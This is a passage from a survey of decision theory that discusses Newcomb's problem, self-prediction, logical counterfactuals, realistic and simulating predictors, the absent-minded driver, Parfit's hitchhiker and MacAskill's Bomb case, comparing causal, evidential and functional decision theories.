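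Levi argues for the strong thesis by considering bets. Suppose Helen can have tea or coffee and prefers tea. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she has tea. She should be willing to pay any price below $10, since she can buy the bet, have tea and keep the difference. If the price she would pay measures her confidence that she will have tea, she must be certain of it. By the weak thesis, coffee is then not one of her options. Since this reasoning applies to every choice, there would never be an inferior option for the rules of rational choice to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign probabilities to her own options.

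Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, challenges the argument. He thinks Helen may be willing to buy the bet and have tea without being willing to buy the bet on its own, since she might refuse it if she had any doubt that she would go on to have tea. Levi replies that someone with this doubt doesn't fully control what she drinks, and so isn't choosing between tea and coffee. But he acknowledges that his argument also assumes that betting prices measure confidence, and a bet on something the bettor controls seems a poor measure of what she expects. One could reasonably give up that assumption and keep the probabilities.

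In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives several more reasons for letting agents assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Someone who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If she is choosing between two job offers and one university raises its salary by $10,000, she may naturally think she has become more likely to accept that offer. If deliberation ruled out such probabilities, hers would have to vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she stopped, though she had learned nothing that could explain either change. She would also have to give up probabilities for other events that depend on her choice. For example, if Hájek is sure that his twin will choose as he does, he can't have a probability for his twin's choice without having one for his own.

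The example of the twin matters for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and let *p* be Helen's probability that she will take one box. Her probability that the opaque box is full is then

q = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

If q is 0.26, for example, p must be 0.2. CDT's calculation uses q, so if Levi is right, Helen isn't entitled to it. Levi accepts this consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. The predictor's reliability, as he understands it, is the probability of a choice given a forecast. To turn this into the probability of a forecast given a choice, Helen needs probabilities for the forecasts, which determine probabilities for her own choices. This objection doesn't apply to Neal's version, in which R is already the probability of a correct forecast given the choice. Levi doesn't object to theories that use only probabilities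 of outcomes given acts, and with R = 0.9 such theories favour taking one box.

Some of the dispute may be about words. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that the thesis holds if confidence is a disposition to bet, but fails if we extend that account of confidence slightly. They think James Joyce, who rejects the thesis, accepts much the same idea under another name. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

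The five-and-ten problem supports only Levi's weak thesis. The agent gets into trouble by proving that it won't take the ten, and playing chicken prevents it from being certain. The example doesn't show that the agent would be wrong to think itself 90% likely to take the ten.

### Determinism and rationality

Even if Helen's brain and surroundings already determine what she will do, she still has something to deliberate about, because her deliberation is part of what determines it. A chess program compares several moves before it plays one, although its code and the position allow only one result. It can do this because it evaluates the moves without first working out which of them it will play.

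Demski and Garrabrant point out that people have no trouble taking the ten, and they don't claim that determinism makes choice impossible. A person who is asked what would happen if she took the five might say that she would have to be blind to do that, but she would still know that the five was worse. Demski and Garrabrant want to know what people are doing when they reason this way, because attempts to write it down as a formal procedure keep failing.

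A predictor can't always correctly tell a deterministic agent what it will do, because the agent might do the opposite of whatever it hears. The predictor could then forecast accurately only by keeping the forecast from the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the stronger claim that even full information about a free agent and its situation would not always allow a prediction, although the agent doesn't choose at random.

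A more serious objection is that explaining how embedded agents behave doesn't tell us which act is rational. Everyone agrees that the ten is better than the five, so the only problem is to build an agent that can work this out. But in Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what the agent should work out.

Suppose the predictor is perfect because it runs Helen's program. Helen then gets $1,000,000 if her program returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both". This is the five-and-ten problem with larger sums. An agent that searches for proofs and plays chicken can prove both conditionals, so it takes one box. A causal decision theorist can agree that both are true and that the agent has no spurious proofs. But she will say they are the wrong conditionals to act on, because if Helen were to take both boxes, the million would still be there. An embedded agent needs some way to evaluate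 actions it won't take, but this doesn't show whether it should treat the forecast as changing with the action.

### What if the program had returned something else?

To settle this, supporters of the embedded view would like a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would be the case if some logical or mathematical falsehood were true. In the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, all such claims are true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle and is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, and false that if he had, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. On the standard theory,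 both are true. The theory also implies both that Helen would get $1,000,000 if her program returned something it can't return and that she would get nothing, so she couldn't use it to choose.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents don't need logical counterfactuals. "My way of deciding recommends one box" can mean that the particular function Helen uses returns "one box", which may be mathematically impossible. It can also mean that whatever function she uses returns "one box", which is possible because she might have used another. The second reading is enough for an agent that isn't certain which function it uses, and people rarely are certain. Schwarz similarly asks why FDT's supporters don't have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a similar idea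 because the predictor forecasts the function the agent really has. Their worry still applies to an artificial agent that can read its own program, and Kocurek agrees that such an agent may need logical counterfactuals.

He thinks philosophers have several workable theories. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to our own. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, much as FDT does. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean, so that we ask what would follow if, for example, "plus" meant something slightly different. This keeps the probabilities consistent. But there are far too many reinterpretations, and Kocurek says context has to determine which are reasonable. We can learn about causes from experiments and statistics, but nobody has a comparable method for learning what depends on a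 mathematical fact.

Garrabrant has suggested using the length of proofs to judge conditionals. Roughly, we should trust a conditional if it has a much shorter proof than any proof that its first part is false. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that gets 5 if it returns 2. If it returns 1, it gets 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent returns 1 only if it is provable in arithmetic that doing so would get it 10. There is no such proof unless arithmetic is inconsistent, because it would lead to a proof in arithmetic of arithmetic's own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent system. So the agent returns 2. There is a fairly short proof that if the agent returns 1, then arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent gets 0, and there is no proof in arithmetic that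 the agent doesn't return 1. By the proposed test, the agent would have got 0 by returning 1. But arithmetic is consistent, so it seems clear that the agent would have got 10.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, but reply that this would still not explain how intelligent agents manage to choose well. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* looks for cases that show why we should want counterfactuals rather than ordinary conditional probabilities. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes that counterfactuals and conditional probabilities should agree in real situations, as EDT requires. They would differ only in hypothetical cases such as Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which EDT agents behave foolishly, but the post doesn't construct a theory that works this way.

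Recent work by Huang and Wen makes parts of the problem more precise. They separate worlds that break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic, such as one where gold has a different atomic number, from worlds where logic itself fails. We can still reason normally about the first kind. In their logic, a function selects the worlds relevant to each supposition. Someone applying the logic to Helen would still have to choose that function, and so decide whether the forecast changes with her program's output.

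Several researchers, including Wyeth and Hutter, have recently tried to make universal agents model their own actions. In another such attempt, Meulemans and colleagues build an answer into the agent's beliefs. When their agent considers an action it was certain not to take, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the one it had assumed. Other agents may behave differently in that universe, because the agent's beliefs can link their policies to its own. With suitable links, two such agents can both cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each expecting that if it defected, the other would too.

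## The view that the answer depends on how the problem is specified

People who defend best policies, dominance reasoning or a theory of embedded agents usually treat Newcomb's problem as one problem with one right answer. Others think the rival answers may not conflict, because each answers a different question about Helen's situation. The story may also leave out a detail that Helen's best choice depends on, such as how the predictor works.

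### The best action, the best policy and the best agent

Cole Wyeth thinks that supporters of CDT, EDT and FDT are often working on different subjects. He distinguishes theories of action, policy and agents, and arranges theories by how much they simplify the relation between an agent and its environment.

| | What it ranks | What the environment can respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Actions | The agent's actions | CDT, AIXI |
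| Policy theory | Policies | The agent's policy as well | FDT, some forms of EDT |
| Agent theory | Things one could build | Anything about the agent, including its program and hardware | Embedded agency |

Action theory ignores what happens inside the decision maker, so it leaves out, for example, the risk that someone who stays up all night will decide badly in the morning. Wyeth thinks this omission usually does little harm, and he knows of no useful industrial application of policy theory. Policy theory allows for other people learning facts about a person's policy, as when someone can tell that a spouse is unfaithful. Agent theory is about what it is best to build, which might be something unintelligent, such as a boat if a flood is coming.

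On this account, CDT can be right about actions while FDT is right about policies. EDT is harder to classify because Everitt and colleagues extended it to repeated decisions in two ways, and Wyeth considers one closer to a theory of actions and the other closer to a theory of policies.

Wyeth's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the details. He thinks someone designing an agent for a world full of predictors like the one in the problem should make it take one box. As a participant, he would also take one box, because he might be the predictor's simulation of him. If he knew that he wasn't, he would take both. If the predictor read his neurons instead of simulating him, he would lose this reason for taking one box.

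This explains how Helen and the person who designs her could get different advice. It doesn't remove the dispute between CDT and EDT, because both rank actions when there is only one round. Wyeth says he would take both boxes if he knew he weren't a simulation. This is CDT's answer to the act question, and a follower of EDT would reject it.

### Judging Helen from inside and from outside

In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, Leong points out that a decision theory can give Helen a way to evaluate her options and, if she knows that she follows it, information about the world, such as what she and people like her will probably do. Leong calls this the *embedded* view. On the *external* view, someone outside the problem uses the theory to rank various agents, none of whom has to follow it.

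The external view avoids the puzzle about what Helen would have won by doing something she was certain not to do. An observer can compare a participant who takes one box with another who takes both, and the story allows for both.

Leong also separates constructing the alternatives from evaluating them. They can be evaluated by expected utility, for example, or by *minimax*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nearly everyone in the debate about Newcomb's problem evaluates the alternatives by expected money, but they disagree about how to construct them. An outside observer faces the same question. He can let the contents of the opaque box vary with the participant's policy, or he can hold them fixed and vary only her act. Both sets of alternatives are consistent from the external view, so taking that view doesn't determine which set to use.

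### FDT as a theory of commitment

Much of the work on UDT and FDT appeared on the forum LessWrong. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests treating this work as a theory of commitment rather than a decision theory. He starts from the uncontroversial point that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor knows a woman's embarrassing secret and could threaten to publish it unless she pays him $100. Making the threat has a small downside for him, so he will do it only if he expects her to pay. If she can bind herself beforehand not to pay, she should, because he will then leave her alone.

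Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who makes it will act as FDT recommends, even in *Bomb*, where that means taking a box that she can see contains a bomb. But she doesn't have to believe that her choice affects a past prediction, or that the act is rational when the time comes. Schmied describes commitment theory as the study of "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

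A two-boxer can accept most of this, since CDT already recommends becoming a reliable one-boxer at eleven. One commenter compared the situation to a familiar one in ethics, where the best rule to adopt may require an act that isn't the best one available.

Schmied calls it tautologically good to make the great commitment, but suppose Helen first thinks of it at half past one. By CDT's standard it is then too late to help her with this predictor, so she would have a reason to make it only if she expected enough benefit from later ones. Schmied replies that in real life nobody has been predicting people closely enough before they make the commitment for this to matter, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has already predicted Helen that closely.

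Another reader objected that supporters of FDT shouldn't give up the word "rational", because the dispute is about what people should do. Schmied doesn't think the new description is enough either. In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full view behind FDT makes sense only with certain metaphysical commitments, which he defends.

### Two games in one story

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified and that people have conflated two different games.

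In one game, the forecast matches Helen's choice with probability R, whichever choice she makes, so she should take only the opaque box if the predictor is good. In the other, the forecast is statistically independent of her choice. The opaque box is then full with the same probability q whatever she takes, so she should take both boxes. If this diagnosis is right, one-boxers and two-boxers are each correct about the game they have in mind.

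Neal replies that the game in which the forecast is independent of the choice isn't Newcomb's problem, because its predictor has no skill. Arithmetic supports him. If that predictor forecasts one box for a share q of people, it is right about a share q of those who take one box and 1 − q of those who take both. These shares are equal only if both are 0.5, so a predictor who is right about 90% of each group can't be making forecasts that are independent of the choice.

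A causal decision theorist doesn't need independence to reach her answer either. She and a follower of EDT may agree on every probability in the story and disagree only about which ones to use.

### A predictor without special powers

Neal rejects this ambiguity, but he thinks the details matter a great deal. In his view, the debate has lasted 57 years because people haven't thought concretely enough about how a predictor could work.

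Neal lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb's problem. Many spell out the usual story, but others are less familiar. The participants are human. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future, and its examination doesn't change how anyone thinks. Each participant is free to change her mind while she deliberates, and has good evidence of the predictor's accuracy. The hardest condition to meet is that, given her choice, nothing she knows about herself should change her confidence in the forecast. Neal allows the probabilities to differ slightly from R, since no real predictor could match it exactly.

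Arif Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face, and José Luis Bermúdez has challenged anyone to describe a realistic case in full. Neal's answer is a predictor who sorts people into categories using facts such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. These facts needn't cause anyone's choice, as long as people in different categories tend to choose differently.

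In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to category A, where 5% take one box. The other 20% belong to category B, where 55% do. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 760 |
| Category B | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 people who take one box (73%) and 760 of the 850 who take both (89%). To make these rates equal, it has to randomize, forecasting one box for everyone in category B and for a randomly selected 13.9% of category A. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. For a participant who believes this figure, EDT values one box at $770,000 and both at $231,000.

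The predictor also has to find out what people in each category do. Asking them isn't reliable, because people may behave differently when the money is real. Neal's predictor therefore lies to a first group, persuading them that it already has a certain accuracy. It then watches what they choose and works out whether choices like theirs would allow that accuracy. If not, it tries a lower figure on a new group. When the claimed and achievable figures match, it can truthfully tell later participants how accurate it is. The achievable accuracy could conceivably keep falling along with the claimed one until both reached 50%, but Neal thinks this is unlikely.

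Shafir and Tversky (1992) provide a little evidence that ordinary information would be enough. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program didn't exist, but 65% took one box. The researchers later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. As Neal points out, these figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to find it. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

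### How much the participant can know

A predictor of this kind works only if participants don't know too much. Suppose Helen knows that she is in category B and that the predictor always forecasts one box for category B. She can infer that the opaque box is full, so under EDT she should take both. If she doesn't know her category and has no other relevant information, her confidence in the forecast should be exactly R, even if she knows all the other numbers.

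Neal also calculates cases between these extremes, using a predictor that is 70% accurate and two categories containing 80% and 20% of the population. Someone who knows her category, but has no idea which choice is common in either, should be 72% confident that the forecast is correct if she is in the larger category and 63% confident if she is in the smaller one. Both figures are close enough to 70% that EDT still recommends one box. But if she starts with strong views about how people in each category behave, her confidence can fall to 29% for one of the choices.

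Real participants also know many things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. While deliberating, Helen might think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes and conclude that a predictor who knows only her category couldn't have foreseen it. Neal admits that this would be hard to rule out in practice. He needs only a situation that we can imagine without magic, and his examples provide one, though it requires a participant who happens to lack such knowledge about herself.

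### Why Neal would take both boxes

Neal argues for taking both boxes in this situation by starting with the smoking lesion problem, where nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke. Followers of EDT can explain this if the lesion causes a desire to smoke. Once a person notices the desire, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Neal changes the example so that everyone has the same desire and the lesion affects which decision rule people use. The desire then no longer indicates who has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking, but Neal thinks one should still smoke.

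His next step is an *impersonal* version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. It puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box if most Torontonians would take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty otherwise. Participants know that the proportion who would take one box is either 80% or 20%. Suppose Helen is from Toronto, thinks these equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that it is full is

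(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both, the probability that the opaque box is empty is 0.8. The expected value under EDT is therefore $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But all Torontonians find the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply to them.

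A one-boxer could answer by comparing people across cities, not just within Toronto. Suppose two cities are the same size, and 80% of people take one box in the first but only 20% do in the second. Across both cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the first city, where the boxes are full. Neal considers a similar comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma and replies that people have no control over which group they belong to. This is true, but EDT doesn't require such control.

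Neal's voting example may give her more trouble. In it, a selfish voter who is both tolerant and conscientious supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter thinks her own vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, but not evidence about anyone else. EDT then advises her to stay at home, even if voting takes almost no effort, because her vote would be bad news about the result. This seems a strange reason not to vote for the candidate she prefers.

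Neal thinks people go wrong in the standard problem because the connection between choice and forecast is so obscure. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80% of the time and might be using church membership, library records or bowling scores. If Helen knew every causal connection between her choice and the forecast, Neal thinks, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, it should also hold when she doesn't know which set is real.

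Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Helen's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns about the connections, so he thinks she faces different decisions before and after, and may reasonably choose differently. Neal's inference is the dominance argument applied to causal connections instead of to the contents of the box. Neal's realistic predictor makes the problem less mysterious, but someone who already rejected dominance reasoning still has grounds to reject it.

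FDT's advice is less clear, because a predictor who uses categories doesn't run or model Helen's decision function. Neal suggests that FDT may therefore recommend taking both boxes. In that case, its followers will usually leave with $1,000, and its supporters can't claim that it makes people richer than CDT does. FDT could instead recommend one box by treating earlier participants' choices as depending on the function Helen is using now, an idea Neal finds rather extravagant.

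### A predictor who simulates the participant

A predictor that relies on categories won't be right 9,999 times in 10,000. A participant's choice might depend on whether she remembers something, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, and also the room she is in. This is far beyond present technology. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy, though Neal thinks a fairly close one may be possible.

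Neal accepts *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A detailed simulation of Helen would then be conscious, and its thoughts would seem just like hers. While she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the person in the room or the simulation the predictor ran earlier. Neal assumes that she wants the real Helen to get the money in either case.

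| | If she is the real Helen | If she is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of choosing one box instead of both | The real Helen gets $1,000 less | The real Helen gets $1,000,000 more |

The simulated Helen makes her choice before the predictor fills the box, and the predictor acts on it. Her choice therefore causes the million dollars to be there. Let w be Helen's credence that she is the simulation. By CDT's standard, the advantage of choosing one box is

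w × 1,000,000 − (1 − w) × 1,000

With one real Helen and one simulated Helen, Neal sets w at 1/2, which gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500. The advantage is positive whenever w is above 1/1,001, so even a small suspicion that she is the simulation would be enough. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. EDT also recommends one box here, by a margin of $999,000 × R, so the case can't show which theory is better.

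The result depends on whether the simulated Helen cares about the real one. If she were indifferent, a choice she made as a simulation would affect nothing she valued. Only the possibility of being real would then matter, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can never rule out being the real Helen.

The number of simulations also matters. Suppose the predictor runs three and predicts the majority choice, and that each Helen can choose at random. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the prediction is still one box, but the real Helen gains $1,000 if she takes both. Neal calculates that the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the real and simulated Helens can usefully make different choices, so it is a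 mistake to treat them as one person making one decision.

### Whether a mechanism changes the problem

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem. He also thinks simulation undermines an argument for EDT. Taking one box seems most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, but if such accuracy requires simulation, CDT also recommends taking one box.

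Neal acknowledges that simulation may violate the conditions of the problem. Helen is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but she doesn't know this if she might be the simulation. On a strict reading, then, the simulation case isn't Newcomb's problem, and Neal would say that a version with near-perfect prediction is impossible. Simulation seems better described as changing the problem than as explaining it, because CDT changes its advice only when the choice can affect what is in the box.

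Simulation also doesn't fully explain why people take one box, since many would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. A predictor might also be very accurate without creating a conscious simulation, just as a mathematician can sometimes prove what a program will print without running it. Neal thinks an unconscious simulation should count as just another way of using categories, though he doesn't argue for this. He admits that we don't understand consciousness well enough to know whether a predictor could model Helen's reasoning too closely for the comparison with categories to hold, yet not create a second Helen. If it could, FDT would recommend taking one box in that case and CDT would recommend taking both.

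Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects to giving the predictor any ordinary mechanism. He thinks the story is perfectly clear but paradoxical, like M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that always goes up and returns to where it began, and so there is no right choice. Suppose the predictor is said to succeed by scanning Helen's brain. If it scans a state that comes before her decision, she could still decide differently. If the state it needs is the decision itself, that state can't have caused an earlier forecast. Slezak compares Newcomb's problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma that Helen plays against herself, since she has to predict her own choice to work out what the predictor did.

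This objection may succeed against a predictor who can never be wrong. But Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time, and the gap between the brain scan and the decision could account for the other 5%. The predictor who uses categories leaves a much larger gap and is still right 77% of the time, without any paradox.

Suppose we tell Helen everything about the mechanism. The predictor used categories and ran no simulation, its accuracy is 77%, and she doesn't know which category she is in. EDT and CDT still recommend opposite choices. The mechanism does affect whether she could have changed the forecast earlier. If the categories depend only on things like height and birthplace, committing at eleven to taking one box wouldn't have changed it, so a causal decision theorist would have seen no reason to commit. EDT recommends taking one box anyway, because her choice is evidence about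 which category she belongs to.

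## Cases in which the best policy and the best act differ

Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may be treating her act as evidence, as EDT requires, or she may be following the policy she would have chosen in advance. To tell these apart, we need cases in which the best policy calls for an act that looks worse when the time comes. One such case is the absent-minded driver problem, which involves no predictor.

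### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

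He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue every time and sleep at the motel. If he can, let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. The plan is worth

V(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit. He knew that he would, and he wants the same things as before, so he seems to have no reason to change his plan. But he might also ask where he is. If he follows the plan, he reaches the first exit on every drive and the second on two drives out of three. His credence that this is the first exit, α, should then be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Choosing p afresh for the rest of the drive, he would maximise

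α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p)

With α = 3/5, the best p is 1/3 instead of 2/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so his α should be 3/4, and for that α the best p is 1/2. Only p = 4/9 is best for the α it produces. His expected payoff from p = 4/9, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, so reconsidering at the exit has made him worse off.

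Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that at one exit the driver decides only what to do there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. The calculation that led to 4/9 breaks this rule, because it lets him reset p for a later exit as well. If he is following the plan of 2/3, his options are worth:

- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
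- Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he planned to continue with probability 4/9, continuing would be worth 28/13 and exiting 16/13, so he would want to continue more often. The two options have equal value only at p = 2/3.

Aumann and colleagues' reasoning is causal, since it holds fixed what the driver does at the other exit. On an evidential view, his choice at one exit is evidence of his choice at the other, so p changes at both. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that EDT also supports the best plan if the driver counts each possible drive once, however many exits it passes. Since every drive reaches an exit, he is again maximising 4p − 3p². If he instead combines EDT with the credence α used above, he maximises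 (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p) and continues with probability 0.53. A commenter who derived this figure explained that the calculation double-counts drives that reach both exits, although each drive has only one payoff.

The best plan always passes the causal and evidential tests, but a plan can pass without being the best. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, a player can win 5 only by going left at one point and right at a later point that looks the same. If she plans always to take a third option, she gets nothing, yet her plan passes the causal test because changing a single choice wouldn't win the 5. Choosing left or right at random at each point would win it a quarter of the time. Passing the causal test is therefore a weaker condition than being the best plan, but plans that pass are easier to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that finding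 the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes plans that pass the causal test as particularly suitable for optimisation algorithms.

Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why anyone needs the extra test. The driver could work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it, which is essentially what UDT recommends, and he would never need a credence about where he was.

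Piccione and Rubinstein weren't convinced by the causal solution either. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think that a change now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They think the puzzle is strongest when he can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue, which is worth 1. If he is following that plan, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and exiting now is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, so on a causal calculation he should exit. But if he always exits, he must be at the first exit and should continue, so CDT gives him no stable answer. Under EDT he should continue, because always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0. Aumann and colleagues' agreement between plan and act therefore depends on the driver being able to randomise.

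### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

EDT supports the driver's plan partly because he learns nothing at an exit that rules out any possible drive. Helen does learn something of this kind if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in its box if it expects her to take only that box on seeing it full, and is right 99% of the time. Her four possible policies are worth:

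| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

Her best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind only when the million is there. In this version, the predictor ignores what she would do with an empty box, so refusing the $1,000 in that case would gain her nothing.

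At two o'clock, Helen sees the million. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both, and so does EDT, because she can already see the contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. Followers of either theory will nearly always find the box empty, because a good predictor can foresee that they would take both boxes if it were full.

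FDT recommends taking one box. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a follower of FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes. In that case, the million probably wouldn't be there.

As in the ordinary problem, CDT's advice could change if the predictor used a simulation. Here, the predictor would show a simulated Helen a full box. The two Helens would then be like the driver at his two exits. Tewolde and colleagues mention simulated agents as one application of their theory. The best plan would pass CDT's test in this case, provided the simulated Helen wanted the real one to get the money.

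### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case named after Derek Parfit has the same structure but needs only a good judge of character. A man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival, but she can't make him pay. Suppose that she judges people correctly 99% of the time, and that dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

- Policy of paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
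- Policy of not paying: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. But once the man is in town, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing, so under CDT he should keep his money. The same is true under EDT, because he already knows that he has survived and paying would be no further evidence of it. If the driver can foresee this, followers of either theory will usually die in the desert.

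William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, applies the usual causal reply to this case, that it can be right to be someone who pays but wrong to pay. He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate everything separately, including acts, rules and kinds of person. He thinks FDT answers the question of which procedure to have, and that it is a mistake to compare it with CDT and EDT as theories of right action.

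A supporter of FDT could accept the distinction but not the division of labour. The hitchhiker needs to be someone who will pay once he reaches town, but if he fully accepts MacAskill's view, he will then believe that paying is a mistake. Unless the hitchhiker has some way to make himself pay anyway, the driver has reason to leave him in the desert.

### Bomb

MacAskill's own example makes following the best policy much less attractive. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person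 in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. To find the best policy, let f be the predictor's failure rate and D the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as losing her life. A policy of taking Left has an expected cost of f × D, because she encounters the bomb only when the predictor is wrong. A policy of taking Right always costs $100. If D is $10 million, Left is the better policy whenever f is below 1 in 100,000. At the stated failure rate, its expected cost is 10^(−17) dollars. According to MacAskill, FDT therefore recommends Left, even though she knows it will kill her.

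MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. It says that if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. The principle doesn't involve probabilities, so the disagreement between CDT and EDT about which ones to use doesn't matter. He adds that someone who thinks we are never completely certain of anything could accept a similar principle for near-certainty.

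Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that Left is the best choice according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill describes the case from the viewpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, but his story also includes a predictor who almost never puts a bomb in front of people who take Left. Demski thinks that anyone who proposes a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does over that whole process. The 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also defends FDT's answer to Bomb, on the grounds that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure.

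MacAskill had a further objection to judging choices by a prior. Suppose he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. His prior apparently still tells him to choose avocado. Demski answers, convincingly in this case, that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, as with Dai's urn. Even judged by the prior, then, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer. Bomb is different because the predictor acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond to what she now sees.

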